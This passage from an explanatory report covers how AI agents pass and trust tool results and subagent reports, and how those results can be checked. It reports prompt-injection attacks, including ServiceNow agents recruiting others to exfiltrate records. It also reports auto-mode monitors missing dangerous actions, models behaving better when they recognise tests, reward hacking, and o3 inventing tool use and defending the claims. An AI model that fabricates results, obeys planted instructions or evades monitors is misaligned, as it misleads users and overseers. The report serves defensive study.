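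The subagent then works on its own, and the main conversation receives only its final report. If Claude waits for the report, it arrives as the result of the Agent call. By default, though, subagents run in the background. According to Anthropic, the tool result then records only that the subagent has started, and the report comes in a later turn. It arrives inside a notification marked as an automated event, so that Claude does not mistake it for a message from the user.

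Claude Code also adds a header to a report returned as a subagent's result, stating that any instructions or claims of approval in the report are the subagent's own words and carry no authority from the user. Claude therefore sees the constitution's rule on subagent answers when it reads the report.

Before Claude reads the report, a program scans it for text that imitates Claude Code's own output. If the report contains a fake system notice or a line that looks like the start of a new turn, the program inserts a backslash so the imitation reads as ordinary text. It also adds a warning line if it finds a fake notice or a mention of permission settings. The program never deletes or rewords anything and, according to Anthropic, doesn't assess whether the content is malicious.

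The scan makes tags harder to forge, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that models rely more on the style of a passage than on its tags. A subagent's report that happens to sound like the user would pass the scan unchanged.

Claude Code marks a subagent's report as partial if the subagent ran out of turns, and adds a note if a server error cut the subagent off. If the subagent had to switch to a fallback model, the report opens with a line noting the switch. Claude can tell which pages the subagent read, and which of them support each sentence, only if the subagent includes that information in the report.

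### The web reader

Claude Code's WebFetch tool works like a subagent on a smaller scale. For most fetches, a second model answers Claude's question about the page. Anthropic describes the tool as "lossy by design", because the question determines what information Claude receives. If the answer is that a page does not mention cancellation fees, the page may well mention them, because Claude may not have asked about them.

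Long pages cause a similar problem. WebFetch reads up to 100,000 characters of a page per call. Since version 2.1.290 of Claude Code, the result for a longer page includes how much went unread. With earlier versions, Claude could have mistaken an answer about the first part of a page for an answer about the whole page.

A tool result's position in the conversation proves little about its origin. Before version 2.1.212 of Claude Code, when the service was overloaded, Claude could receive the text of an error message as if it were the content of a web page, or search results from WebSearch. Claude Code now retries the call and returns a proper error if the call still fails.

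Anthropic suggests that Claude can get more from a page by fetching it again with a more specific question or by downloading the unprocessed page with an ordinary command. In the refund example, a more specific question might lead the small model to the right sentence, but only downloading the page lets Claude read it without that model.

Full text exposes the agent to everything a stranger wrote on the page. In *Claude API*, Willison quotes Anthropic's recommendation that developers use its fetching tool, which returns whole pages, only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. A condensed answer keeps most of a hostile page out of the main conversation, although the small model may repeat a planted instruction.

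### What gets lost between agents

Subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. Suppose a subagent in the lowest layer looks up the refund period with WebFetch. The figure then passes through five model calls or agents: the web reader, three subagents and the main Claude. If each independently kept the figure right with probability *r*, the final figure would be correct with probability *r*⁵, or about 90% for *r* = 0.98.

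The 0.98 is invented, and the formula probably exaggerates the danger for a bare number. Copying "30 days" from one report to the next is easy, so most of the risk lies in the first reading of a long page. Qualifications are more fragile. A chain of reports might go like this:

1. The web reader writes, "The page seems to give 90 days, though this may apply only to flexible fares."
2. The subagent writes, "Refund period: 90 days (flexible fares)."
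3. The orchestrator tells the customer, "You can get a refund within 90 days."

Each writer shortens the text reasonably, but the doubt is lost in the second step and the condition in the third, so the orchestrator never sees the doubt. Anthropic warns that the main agent may summarise the subagent's final report again for the user, so even a good report can lose information. A developer who wants the user to see the subagent's exact words has to ask for them in the main agent's instructions.

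### Checks on delegated work, and their error rates

Claude Code has a further set of checks in auto mode, which is now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions. In this mode, a model called the classifier decides whether riskier actions may go ahead, so that the user does not have to approve each one. Anthropic lists three points at which it checks subagents:

- Before a subagent starts, the classifier reviews the task description and can block it.
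- While the subagent works, its actions go through the same checks as the main agent's.
- When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and report. If it finds something suspicious, Claude still gets the report, with a security warning at the top.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why delegation is checked both before the hand-over to a subagent and on return. Inside the subagent, the orchestrator's description takes the place of the user's message, so any task looks authorised. A task the user never asked for should therefore be caught before the hand-over. The check on return exists because a subagent that started out harmless may read a planted instruction partway through and follow it.

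The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the tool results so that hostile text in them cannot influence the decision. Anthropic acknowledges that, as a result, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got its information. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never gave, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the number in a query or made it up. A separate detector scans tool results and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to hijack the agent.

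Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026 and again in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by employees' agents (March) | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted (March) | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out (March) | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
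| Dangerous commands also shown to paid testers (August) | 1,053 | Missed 11%; the testers missed 86% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, inserted into real coding sessions (August) | Not given | Missed 7%, down from 12% before changes |
| Planted instructions, tested by Trajectory Labs (August) | 720 | None succeeded |

The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The paid testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and may have been less careful than usual. The zero in the last row is weak evidence for the extra safeguards, because the latest Claude models resisted almost all of the same attacks without them, with only 0.09% succeeding. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher's attack on auto mode later in August worked in 60% to 80%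 of a handful of runs.

None of these figures measures the check on returning reports or the detector for tool results on its own, so they give little idea of how often a compromised subagent's report gets through without a warning. Even a warning may not help much. Panthi and Abdelfattah found that warnings helped their agents only when they came with a list of other tools to try.

More importantly for the refund example, auto mode checks for dangerous actions and planted instructions. If a subagent misreported a number from a public page, its report would arrive with the usual header and no warning.

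### Agents as tools in OpenAI's SDK

OpenAI's Agents SDK offers two ways to involve a second agent. In a handoff, the second agent takes over the conversation and sees its history by default. When the second agent serves as a tool, the first agent keeps control of the conversation, writes the second agent's input, and receives its final output as a tool result.

The choice between a handoff and using an agent as a tool affects who can catch a mistake. After a handoff, the specialist that read the refund page answers the customer directly, so no other agent can leave out any uncertainty it expressed, but nobody reviews the answer either. When the specialist is used as a tool, the first agent could review its answer, although by default it sees only the final output. Under OpenAI's chain of command, that output has no authority. The developer can write a function that changes the output, for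 example by adding the specialist's sources, or can require the specialist to answer in a fixed structure. Claude Code makes more of these decisions for the developer than the SDK does, since the SDK leaves the contents of the answer largely to the developer.

### Agent2Agent and remote agents

A subagent runs inside the deployer's own system, where someone can open its log, while a remote agent runs in another organisation's system. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different organisations work together without sharing their instructions, tools or memory. The caller sends a message, and the remote agent replies with messages, progress reports and finished pieces of work called artifacts.

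The caller finds a suitable agent by reading agent cards, files in which each remote agent's operator describes the agent's skills and how to connect to it. Like the tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol, the card is a self-description. The project's sample code comes with a warning to treat any agent outside the developer's control, and everything it sends, as potentially untrusted. The warning specifically includes the card, because a developer may paste the card's description into a model's prompt, where it could act as a prompt injection.

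The protocol's roles may lead a model to give the caller too much authority. A message from the calling side has the role "user", whether a person or another agent wrote it. The remote agent's developer has to decide how much authority to give the caller, much as the application determines what a user message means in the agent loop.

Suppose the travel company asks the airline's own agent about refunds instead of summarising the airline's website. This removes one intermediary, and the airline is the right organisation to ask. But if the airline's agent uses a small model to read the same page, the travel company may get the same "90 days", and now it can't check that agent's log to find out why.

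### Whether models trust other agents more than people

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested 18 models from July 2025 or earlier as agents with access to a computer's command line. They used three routes to try to get each agent to install and run malware. They tried six versions of the request up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded.

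| Route of the malicious request | Vulnerable models |
|---|---|
| Directly from the person using the agent | 17 of 18 |
| In a document the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 |
| From another agent, which had read it in a document | 18 of 18 |

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Llama 4 refused a request to run malware when it came from a person or a document, but carried it out for another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused it only when it came from a document. The agents still answered the user's question correctly while the malware ran.

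The differences between the routes rest on very few models, though. The results for a person and another agent differ by one model, and those for a document and another agent differ by three. The scoring also hides most of the variation, because a model that complied once in up to 18 attempts counts the same as one that always complied.

The design of the third test matters more, because the researchers set up the receiving agent solely to carry out the calling agent's instructions and return the output. The caller has authority over the receiving agent, so obedience doesn't show that a model trusts other agents in general. The test also examines an order sent from the orchestrator down to a subagent. A subagent's answer goes the other way, and none of the three tests measures how readily an orchestrator believes it.

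The experiment shows how a request can gain authority as it passes between agents. A stranger wrote the document containing the request, the first agent read it, and the second agent received the request as an instruction from its caller. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw the same thing between CaMeL agents.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) studies attacks on the coordination between agents. These attacks target the information an orchestrator uses to decide what happens next, rather than an agent's main output. The paper reports that they succeed even where earlier attacks on the same models and frameworks fail. They are more closely related to the problem of returned answers, because an orchestrator has to act on what its subagents report about their progress. Even if it ignores every instruction in a report, it can still choose which agent to call next based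 on a false status message.

An older experiment suggests that models can trust humans more than other agents. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) had models play trust games, in which a player decides how much money to send to a partner who may or may not return some of it. Most models sent more when told that their partner was a human rather than another agent. Most could also follow an instruction to trust less, but only a few, such as GPT-4, could also follow one to trust more.

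These are old models in an artificial game, and sending a few dollars is not much like running a command. Still, the two results are compatible, because a model may be wary of a partner described as an AI and yet obey an agent in the position of its user. If so, the role a developer gives an agent affects the model's behavior more than the fact that it is an agent.

### The ServiceNow case

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work, and its Now Assist agents can find each other and share tasks. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that a user with few permissions could plant text in a record that led a harmless agent to recruit a more powerful one. The second agent could then read or change records that the user was not allowed to see, and send their contents out by email.

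The attack worked because the agents acted with the rights of the person who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the text. If an administrator asked an agent to deal with the record, the planted instruction ran with an administrator's rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during AppOmni's test but did not stop the attack.

AppOmni attributed the problem to default settings, which put agents in the same team and made them discoverable to each other. ServiceNow replied that the agents were working as intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells security products for this kind of software, and its report describes a demonstration rather than a known theft. But the demonstration relied on a combination of agents that the customer had probably never considered as a group and, like Invariant Labs' attack on GitHub, needed no fault in any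 single component.

AppOmni recommended that customers require human approval for powerful agents, divide agents into separate teams by task, and monitor what they do. Dividing agents into teams seems the most dependable of the three, since an agent can't recruit another agent that it can't reach.

### Remedies

The most direct way for a subagent to fix a missing source is to return the source with its answer. It could give the address of each page, the exact sentence it relied on, and anything it looked for but didn't find. A simple program could then check that the sentence appears on the page, which would probably expose the "90 days".

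A source helps only if someone uses it well. In Sun and colleagues' robot test, GPT-4o often misjudged the detector's list even when it also had the picture. An accurate quotation can also mislead if the subagent leaves out an exception in the next sentence.

In Claude Code, Claude can resume most finished subagents with their full history, including every tool result they received, so it could ask one to quote the passage behind a claim. Some built-in subagents run only once and cannot be resumed. Claude Code also stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file, but deletes it after 30 days by default. Someone investigating a complaint after that might have only the subagent's report.

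Typed answers restrict the form of what a subagent may return. As in CaMeL and FIDES, this can keep out a planted instruction but not a wrong number. A more useful type would also record uncertainty. It could have one field for the number of days, another for the fares that number applies to, and a third for whether the page explicitly rules out a limit or doesn't mention one. The orchestrator could still ignore the extra fields, but a summariser could no longer drop their contents without leaving them visibly empty.

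A developer can also limit what a subagent may do according to what it reads. A subagent that reads public web pages has little need for a command line or a customer database. In Claude Code, a subagent inherits nearly all of the main agent's tools unless the developer lists the ones it should have. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that can read and search files but not change them. Claude Code also never treats a message from another agent as the user's approval or lets one change a subagent's permissions, regardless of how the models interpret the message.

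Lupinacci and colleagues point out that an agent can misuse even a tool meant for a single harmless purpose if the tool accepts more than its designer intended. Even if the subagent is limited, the orchestrator still has all of its own rights when it reads the report. Under FIDES's rule, the report inherits the web page's untrusted label, so the limits should also apply to whatever the orchestrator does next.

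Lastly, Agent2Agent lets an operator attach a digital signature to its agent card, so that a caller can check who issued the card and whether anyone has altered it since. This makes it harder for an impostor to pose as the airline's agent, and it gives the travel company a reliable record of which agent it meant to ask. However, the signature covers only the agent's description of itself, not the truth of its later answers. The airline's real agent could still misread the refund page and give the travel company the wrong number.

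## Simulated and invented tool results

Some tool results are written entirely by a language model, with no page or other source behind them. Developers arrange this on purpose when they test or train agents with simulated tools. An agent can also invent a result without being asked, by telling the user about a lookup it never made.

### A model in place of the tool

Testing an agent on a real bank account is dangerous, and programming a convincing imitation takes a long time. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems with ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools. The simulator generates a plausible result from the tool's description, the agent's call and the steps so far. An adversarial version also searches for circumstances in which the agent is likely to do harm. Another model then evaluates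 the record of the run to determine whether the agent did anything dangerous.

The ToolEmu benchmark has 36 toolkits and 144 test cases. Human judges thought 68.8% of the failures it found could happen with real tools. ToolEmu is therefore good for finding behaviour worth checking, but a count of its failures would overstate how many are real.

*PhGPO* (2026), which trains agents to plan long series of tool calls, describes a similar simulator in more detail. The simulator receives the user's request, the recent tool calls, the current tool's name and description, and the arguments. It must return only something that looks like a real return value, such as a status message. Ordinary code then removes the explanatory phrases and formatting that language models tend to add.

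A simulator of this kind has no database to consult, so it makes up facts, which limits what a test can find. If the travel company tested its assistant with a simulated web tool, the simulator would write an answer about the airline's refund terms without any page to summarise. The test therefore could not reveal that the real tool misreports 30 days as 90 when it summarises the airline's page.

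### Petri, and models that notice the test

Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, uses simulated tools to test models for misconduct. A researcher briefly describes a situation, such as the model receiving private information that could clear someone's name. An auditor model then simulates the users and tools over several turns with the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

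The auditor's improvisation can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) lists avoidable clues such as tool responses that contradict each other, users who behave implausibly, and obviously planted temptations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes it look safer than it is. Other clues are part of the scenario itself, such as giving the model unusual authority, and researchers can't remove those without changing what they are testing.

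Anthropic tried two ways to reduce test awareness. One was a classifier that checks what the auditor is about to send and triggers a rewrite if it seems implausible. The other was adding concrete background to the scenarios so that the auditor had less to make up. On Claude models, the classifier alone lowered the rate of test awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new scenarios alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. These figures count only cases where the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned a test. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to fall too, but does not yet have concrete evidence of how much.

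Several models also took fewer unrequested drastic actions in the more realistic tests, but this doesn't necessarily mean they behaved better. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed or ignored the temptation because it now came later and was surrounded by mundane material.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments to Petri's auditor. The audits tested for reward hacking, in which a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The audits' realism win rate, which measures how hard it is to tell an audit from a real session, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. So the artificial feel of the earlier audits may not have distorted this measurement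 much, although the new audits were presumably still not hard to tell from real sessions.

It is also hard to show that awareness of a test causes good behaviour. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research no longer considers a correlation in its results to be clear evidence that GPT-5 refrains from deception because it suspects a test.

Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that runs tests with the model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see the results as neutral.

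### Simulated tools in training

Agents also practise on simulated tools. An agent may make millions of tool calls during reinforcement learning, and *GTM* (2025) argues that waiting for real services to reply slows training dramatically and that paying for each call can make it unaffordable. GTM instead uses a single model that imitates many tools. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), reasoning models write the feedback the agent receives, even without access to the real environment's data.

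*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses a free model with 8 billion parameters to simulate both the tools and the user. It argues that the simulation need not reproduce the real world perfectly, because a weak simulator limits what the agent can learn from but not necessarily how good the agent becomes. The paper cites ZeroSearch, which trained search agents on simulated searches. Agents trained with a simulator of 7 billion parameters did about as well as those trained with real search, and agents trained with one of 14 billion could do better.

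Search may be unusually well suited to simulation, because it changes nothing. An agent can learn when to search and how to use what it finds even if the pages are fictional. A payment is harder to simulate, because it should lower one balance, raise another and add a line to a log, and later calls should reflect all three changes.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on both kinds of call. Each of the 400 samples gave the model the stored data before the call, the call and the tool's code. The model had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data, and a program compared its predictions with the results of running the code.

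| Number of changes the call should make | Samples | New state entirely correct (range across seven models) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% |

The large updates that models got right mostly repeated one simple change many times, so the partial recovery in the last row is probably not a sign of skill.

The models were much better at giving the correct reply than at updating the state correctly. On calls that should change something, GLM-5 gave exactly the right reply 81.7% of the time but the right new state only 21.3% of the time. When a call should have made three or more changes and the model got the state wrong, four of the models still gave a perfect reply in 50% to 64% of cases. An agent practising payments with such a model would read that a transfer had gone through, might later find the money still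 in the account, and could then learn to pay every bill twice.

This scoring is strict because one wrong field makes the whole state wrong, and some fields, such as the time the code ran, are impossible to predict. The models also answered without extended reasoning. In other respects, the test was easier than real simulation. Every sample started from a correct state, so errors could not build up from one call to the next, and the models could read the tool's code. Simulation is most useful when that code is unavailable, since a developer who has it could just run it, and a simulator without the code has less information than these models did.

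Liu and colleagues argue that such errors corrupt the signal that agents learn from. However, they evaluated the simulators and did not compare agents trained on accurate and inaccurate simulations. Together with ZeroSearch's results, this suggests that simulated training can work well for tools that only retrieve information but is still unproven for tools that change things.

Testing can also hide the problem. PhGPO's agents were trained and tested with simulated tools, so their scores don't show how well they would work with real services. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) notes that robotics researchers have studied this kind of gap extensively. It proposes sorting the differences between simulation and reality into four groups: what the agent observes, what it can do, how its actions change the environment, and what earns a reward. The errors in EnvSimBench are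 especially troublesome because the environment changes incorrectly while the agent's observations are correct.

### Results that an agent never received

In 2025, the research organisation Transluce studied a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that it often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken. In one conversation, o3 said it had run code on its own laptop and copied the numbers into its answer, although it had no laptop and no tool for running code. When users challenged such claims, the model often defended them with more invented details.

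Transluce suggested several possible causes. Training that rewards only correct final answers may encourage guessing, and pretending to use a code tool might help a model reach the right answer on some problems. The model also had no access to its reasoning from earlier turns, so if a user asked how it had obtained a number, it had to reconstruct an explanation, and having run code is a plausible one.

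OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that o3 sometimes made false claims about what it had done, and that earlier models tended to make up information when a tool they needed was unreliable. To discourage this, OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible. OpenAI switched off the browsing tool or made it return error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting it could not finish. It then measured how often the model's answer was deceptive.

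| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Web questions with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the agent can't remove | 47% | 17% |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% |

The tests that showed these large improvements closely resemble the training, so real conversations are a better guide to whether the improvements extend to ordinary use. OpenAI ran a monitor on the models' reasoning in a large sample of conversations representative of real use, and it flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses as deceptive and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. The rate fell by a little over half, compared with more than four-fifths in the test with broken tools. The two declines are not strictly comparable, because the monitor also looks for many other kinds of deception. On an internal data set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the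 deceptive conversations. Because it works from the model's reasoning, it may miss an invented result that the reasoning treats as real.

In March 2026, OpenAI ran the deception tests again for GPT-5.4 Thinking and added a test for a behaviour it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking, which it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". This is almost the reverse of inventing a result, because the model does call the tool but has no genuine reason to.

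An agent can also receive a result and report a different one. Apollo Research gave models one tool for taking measurements and another for reporting them to an auditor, then checked whether the reports were honest. This was one of 24 test environments, some of which gave models other incentives to act covertly. Averaged over all 24, GPT-5 took covert actions 2.46% of the time and o3 5.12%. A version of GPT-5 trained only to be helpful did so 28.36% of the time, which suggests that GPT-5's low rate depends on safety training and not just on ability.

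### Why the application has to write tool messages

A language model continues text, and the most natural continuation of a tool call is a tool result. If nothing stopped it, the model could write the call, a believable result and an answer in one go. So the application has to stop the model at the end of the call, run the tool, and add the real result under the tool role.

If the model could write that tag, the tag would no longer be evidence that a tool had run. The model's own guesses might also mislead it, because a guess in the tool role could influence its later steps more than the same guess in its own message, as in Bronder's first test.

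The role does not help a customer who reads only "I checked the airline's site, and you have 90 days", because the message format does not connect that sentence to a particular result.

### Signed receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes NabaOS, a system that makes this connection automatically. It handles a question about email as follows.

1. The model asks to search the user's email for messages from Alice.
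2. The runtime, the software around the model, performs the search and creates a receipt. The receipt records the tool, the arguments, the result, the time, the number of items found and a few facts such as their senders.
3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key, and gives the model the search results and the receipt's number but not the key.
4. The model writes its answer and tags each claim with its basis, such as a tool result, an inference or an outside source. It also gives the number of the receipt that supports the claim.
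5. A program looks up each receipt, checks its signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts. The user sees how well the evidence supports the answer.

(Basu takes the categories in step 4 from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the sources of knowledge.)

The signature is

s = HMAC(K, id | tool | H(arguments) | H(result) | time).

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one character of the text does. HMAC combines the joined fields with the secret key K to produce the signature s. To check a receipt, a program with the key repeats the calculation and compares the new signature with s. The two won't match if someone has attached the receipt to a different result or changed the tool or the time. A model without K can't produce a valid signature for a call that never took place.

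The formula printed in the paper leaves out the item count and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. A checker could still recover both from the original result if the runtime has kept it.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 made-up scenarios in four languages, with errors inserted into 1,200 of them. The table compares NabaOS with a classifier that uses only features of the answer's text.

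| Error in the agent's answer | Caught by NabaOS | Caught by the text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| Gives the wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| Changes a fact in the result | 89.1% | 68% |
| Presents an inference as a fact from the tool | 82.3% | 72% |
| Says the tool found nothing when it found something | 91.3% | 60% |
| Cites a web page the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

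NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates in the table for the six kinds of error, which were equally common, average 87%. Basu does not explain the difference.

Even a 4% false alarm rate matters if invented calls are rare. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 answers refer to a call that never happened. At these rates, NabaOS would flag about 19 of them and about 39 of the other 980, so two out of three warnings would be wrong. NabaOS also relies on the model to tag its claims. Models failed to do so in about 8% to 15% of responses, and NabaOS treats those responses as unsupported.

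A receipt is possible only if the deployer's own runtime makes the call. For an autonomous agent whose internal calls the runtime doesn't control, NabaOS falls back on checks such as reopening every cited page. This takes longer, and a page may have changed in the meantime.

### Who signs the receipt

HMAC uses the same key to sign and to check, so anyone who can check a NabaOS receipt can also forge one. The receipts are adequate for protecting a deployer from its own model, but less useful in a dispute with a customer, because the deployer could have forged them.

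*Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses public-key signatures, which outsiders can check but not forge. It sorts information by origin into seven classes, including what the user has confirmed, what a tool has verified and what the model has narrated. The software provides no way to sign text from the model or untrusted text from a tool. Its receipts record whether the call ran and whether it succeeded. A field like that could help keep a simulated bank balance from passing as a real one, if the test software fills it in accurately.

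In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives the call signs the receipt instead of the agent's side. The receipt has the form

receipt = Sign(service's private key, Encrypt(owner's public key, details)).

The details include an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time. Only the agent's owner can read them, but the owner can't create a receipt that the service did not sign. A signed receipt would be stronger evidence in a dispute, but every service the agent uses would have to cooperate.

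*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed four vendors and found that two offered some form of cryptographic signing for tool calls or the reasoning behind them. Anthropic, for example, signs Claude's reasoning so that its servers can confirm that Claude wrote it. This guards against developers altering the reasoning, but it does not certify what the tool returned. Amazon's Bedrock service keeps audit logs but does not sign each call. Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of tamper-protected records in the research they surveyed.

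Receipts also create a privacy problem. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipt logs can retain sensitive source material or identifiers that someone could link to a person, so deployers need to restrict access to the logs and limit how long they keep them. Storing only hashes reduces this risk, but then an investigator can't read the result unless someone else has kept a copy.

### What a receipt proves

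A valid receipt shows what a tool returned, for which arguments and when, assuming that the signer is honest and has kept the key safe. Basu notes that the receipt is still valid if the tool returns incorrect data. *Actions with Receipts* reports the integrity of its records separately from whether the evidence supports the claim, which makes the two harder to confuse.

In Basu's test, claims with the highest trust rating were correct 98.7% of the time, and most of the remaining errors came from the benchmark's tools, whose outputs were simulated. The 1.3% error rate therefore mainly reflects how often those simulated outputs were wrong. An agent with less reliable tools could have a much higher error rate under the same rating.

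If the travel company's assistant never calls its web tool and invents the 90-day limit, no receipt exists, and NabaOS would probably catch the invention. If the assistant calls the tool but the small model misreads the page, the runtime signs a receipt for "refunds within 90 days". The assistant's answer matches the receipt exactly, so the customer sees the wrong figure with the highest trust rating. Epistemic Guard doesn't sign a model's prose, but that might not prevent this error either, because the runtime receives the small model's sentence as tool output.

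A receipt from closer to the source would be more useful. If the airline's server signed the page it sent, the hash would cover the text with the 30-day limit, and anyone with a copy of the page could prove what it said. But like a validator in FIDES, the receipt would help only if the web tool passed on the page along with its summary.

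## Who is responsible for a wrong tool result

A signed receipt can prove that the web tool returned "90 days", but it doesn't establish who is liable if a customer loses money by relying on that answer. Courts and legislators have mostly dealt with the deployer, the company that gives the customer the answer. They have done less about the suppliers of the tools and models the deployer uses, and the main new law on suppliers does not cover the kind of loss in the refund example.

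### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling also involves an airline and a false 90-day limit. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the website's chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The answer linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not consider requests after the trip.

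Moffatt paid the full fare in both directions and applied for the reduction six days after the first booking. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so the airline could update the chatbot. But Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia. Christopher Rivers, the member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which meant that Moffatt had to prove five things:

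- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It was careless in making the statement.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- That reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, among which it counted the chatbot, and it did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". (The words about a separate legal entity are his paraphrase. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) attributes them to the airline.)

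Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The link to the correct rule did not help Air Canada, because customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more trustworthy than another. The airline's defence based on its contract terms also failed, because it did not submit the relevant part of them.

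He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Two sums in the decision are each wrong by $10 in the airline's favour, so the damages should apparently have been $670.88.

### What the ruling leaves open

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision does not show whether a language model wrote the answer or whether another company supplied the software. No supplier took part in the case, and Rivers did not have to consider whether the airline could recover the money from one.

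The ruling also has limited legal weight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to a mailing list on private law, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons thinks its effect is limited to the case itself. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law, which had dealt with automated tools programmed in advance.

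That step may matter because a company can read a fixed reply before any customer does, whereas nobody at the travel company saw the "90 days" before the customer did. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he did not have to say what reasonable care would require, because the airline apparently offered no evidence of having taken any. A deployer that could show regular testing and a second check on important figures might have a stronger defense.

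American courts sometimes assess care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose one answer in 1,000 gives a wrong refund limit that a second look at the full page would correct, and each such answer costs a customer $300. The average loss is then 30 cents per answer, so the travel company should make the check if it costs less than that. These figures are invented. A real court would need to know how often the web tool misreads a page, and few deployers are likely to have measured this.

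*The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a different basis for liability, called apparent authority. A company may have to honour what its agent says if the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to rely on that agent. A chatbot with the company's branding and an official customer service role fits this well. (The article gives Air Canada's limit as 90 days after the flight, whereas the chatbot counted from the date of the ticket. People also change conditions when they summarise.)

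The choice between these two bases matters in the refund example. The customer booked 49 days ago, so the real 30-day limit had already passed when she asked, and a correct answer would not have got her money back. Damages for misrepresentation put her in the position she would have been in without the false statement, so she would have a claim only if she acted on that statement, for example by cancelling a flight she would otherwise have taken.

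Under apparent authority, she could in principle recover the refund itself, but only from a company whose agent had promised one. The travel company's assistant only described another company's terms, and the airline did nothing to present the assistant as its own. The rest of this discussion assumes that she cancelled the flight because of the answer and lost the fare.

Commentators were still relying on *Moffatt* in 2026. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* adds that when a system invents a policy and the company delivers it through its own support channel, the policy carries the same authority as a real one for both the customer and a court reviewing it later. The same is true when a summariser misreads a policy.

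### Suppliers under the EU's Product Liability Directive

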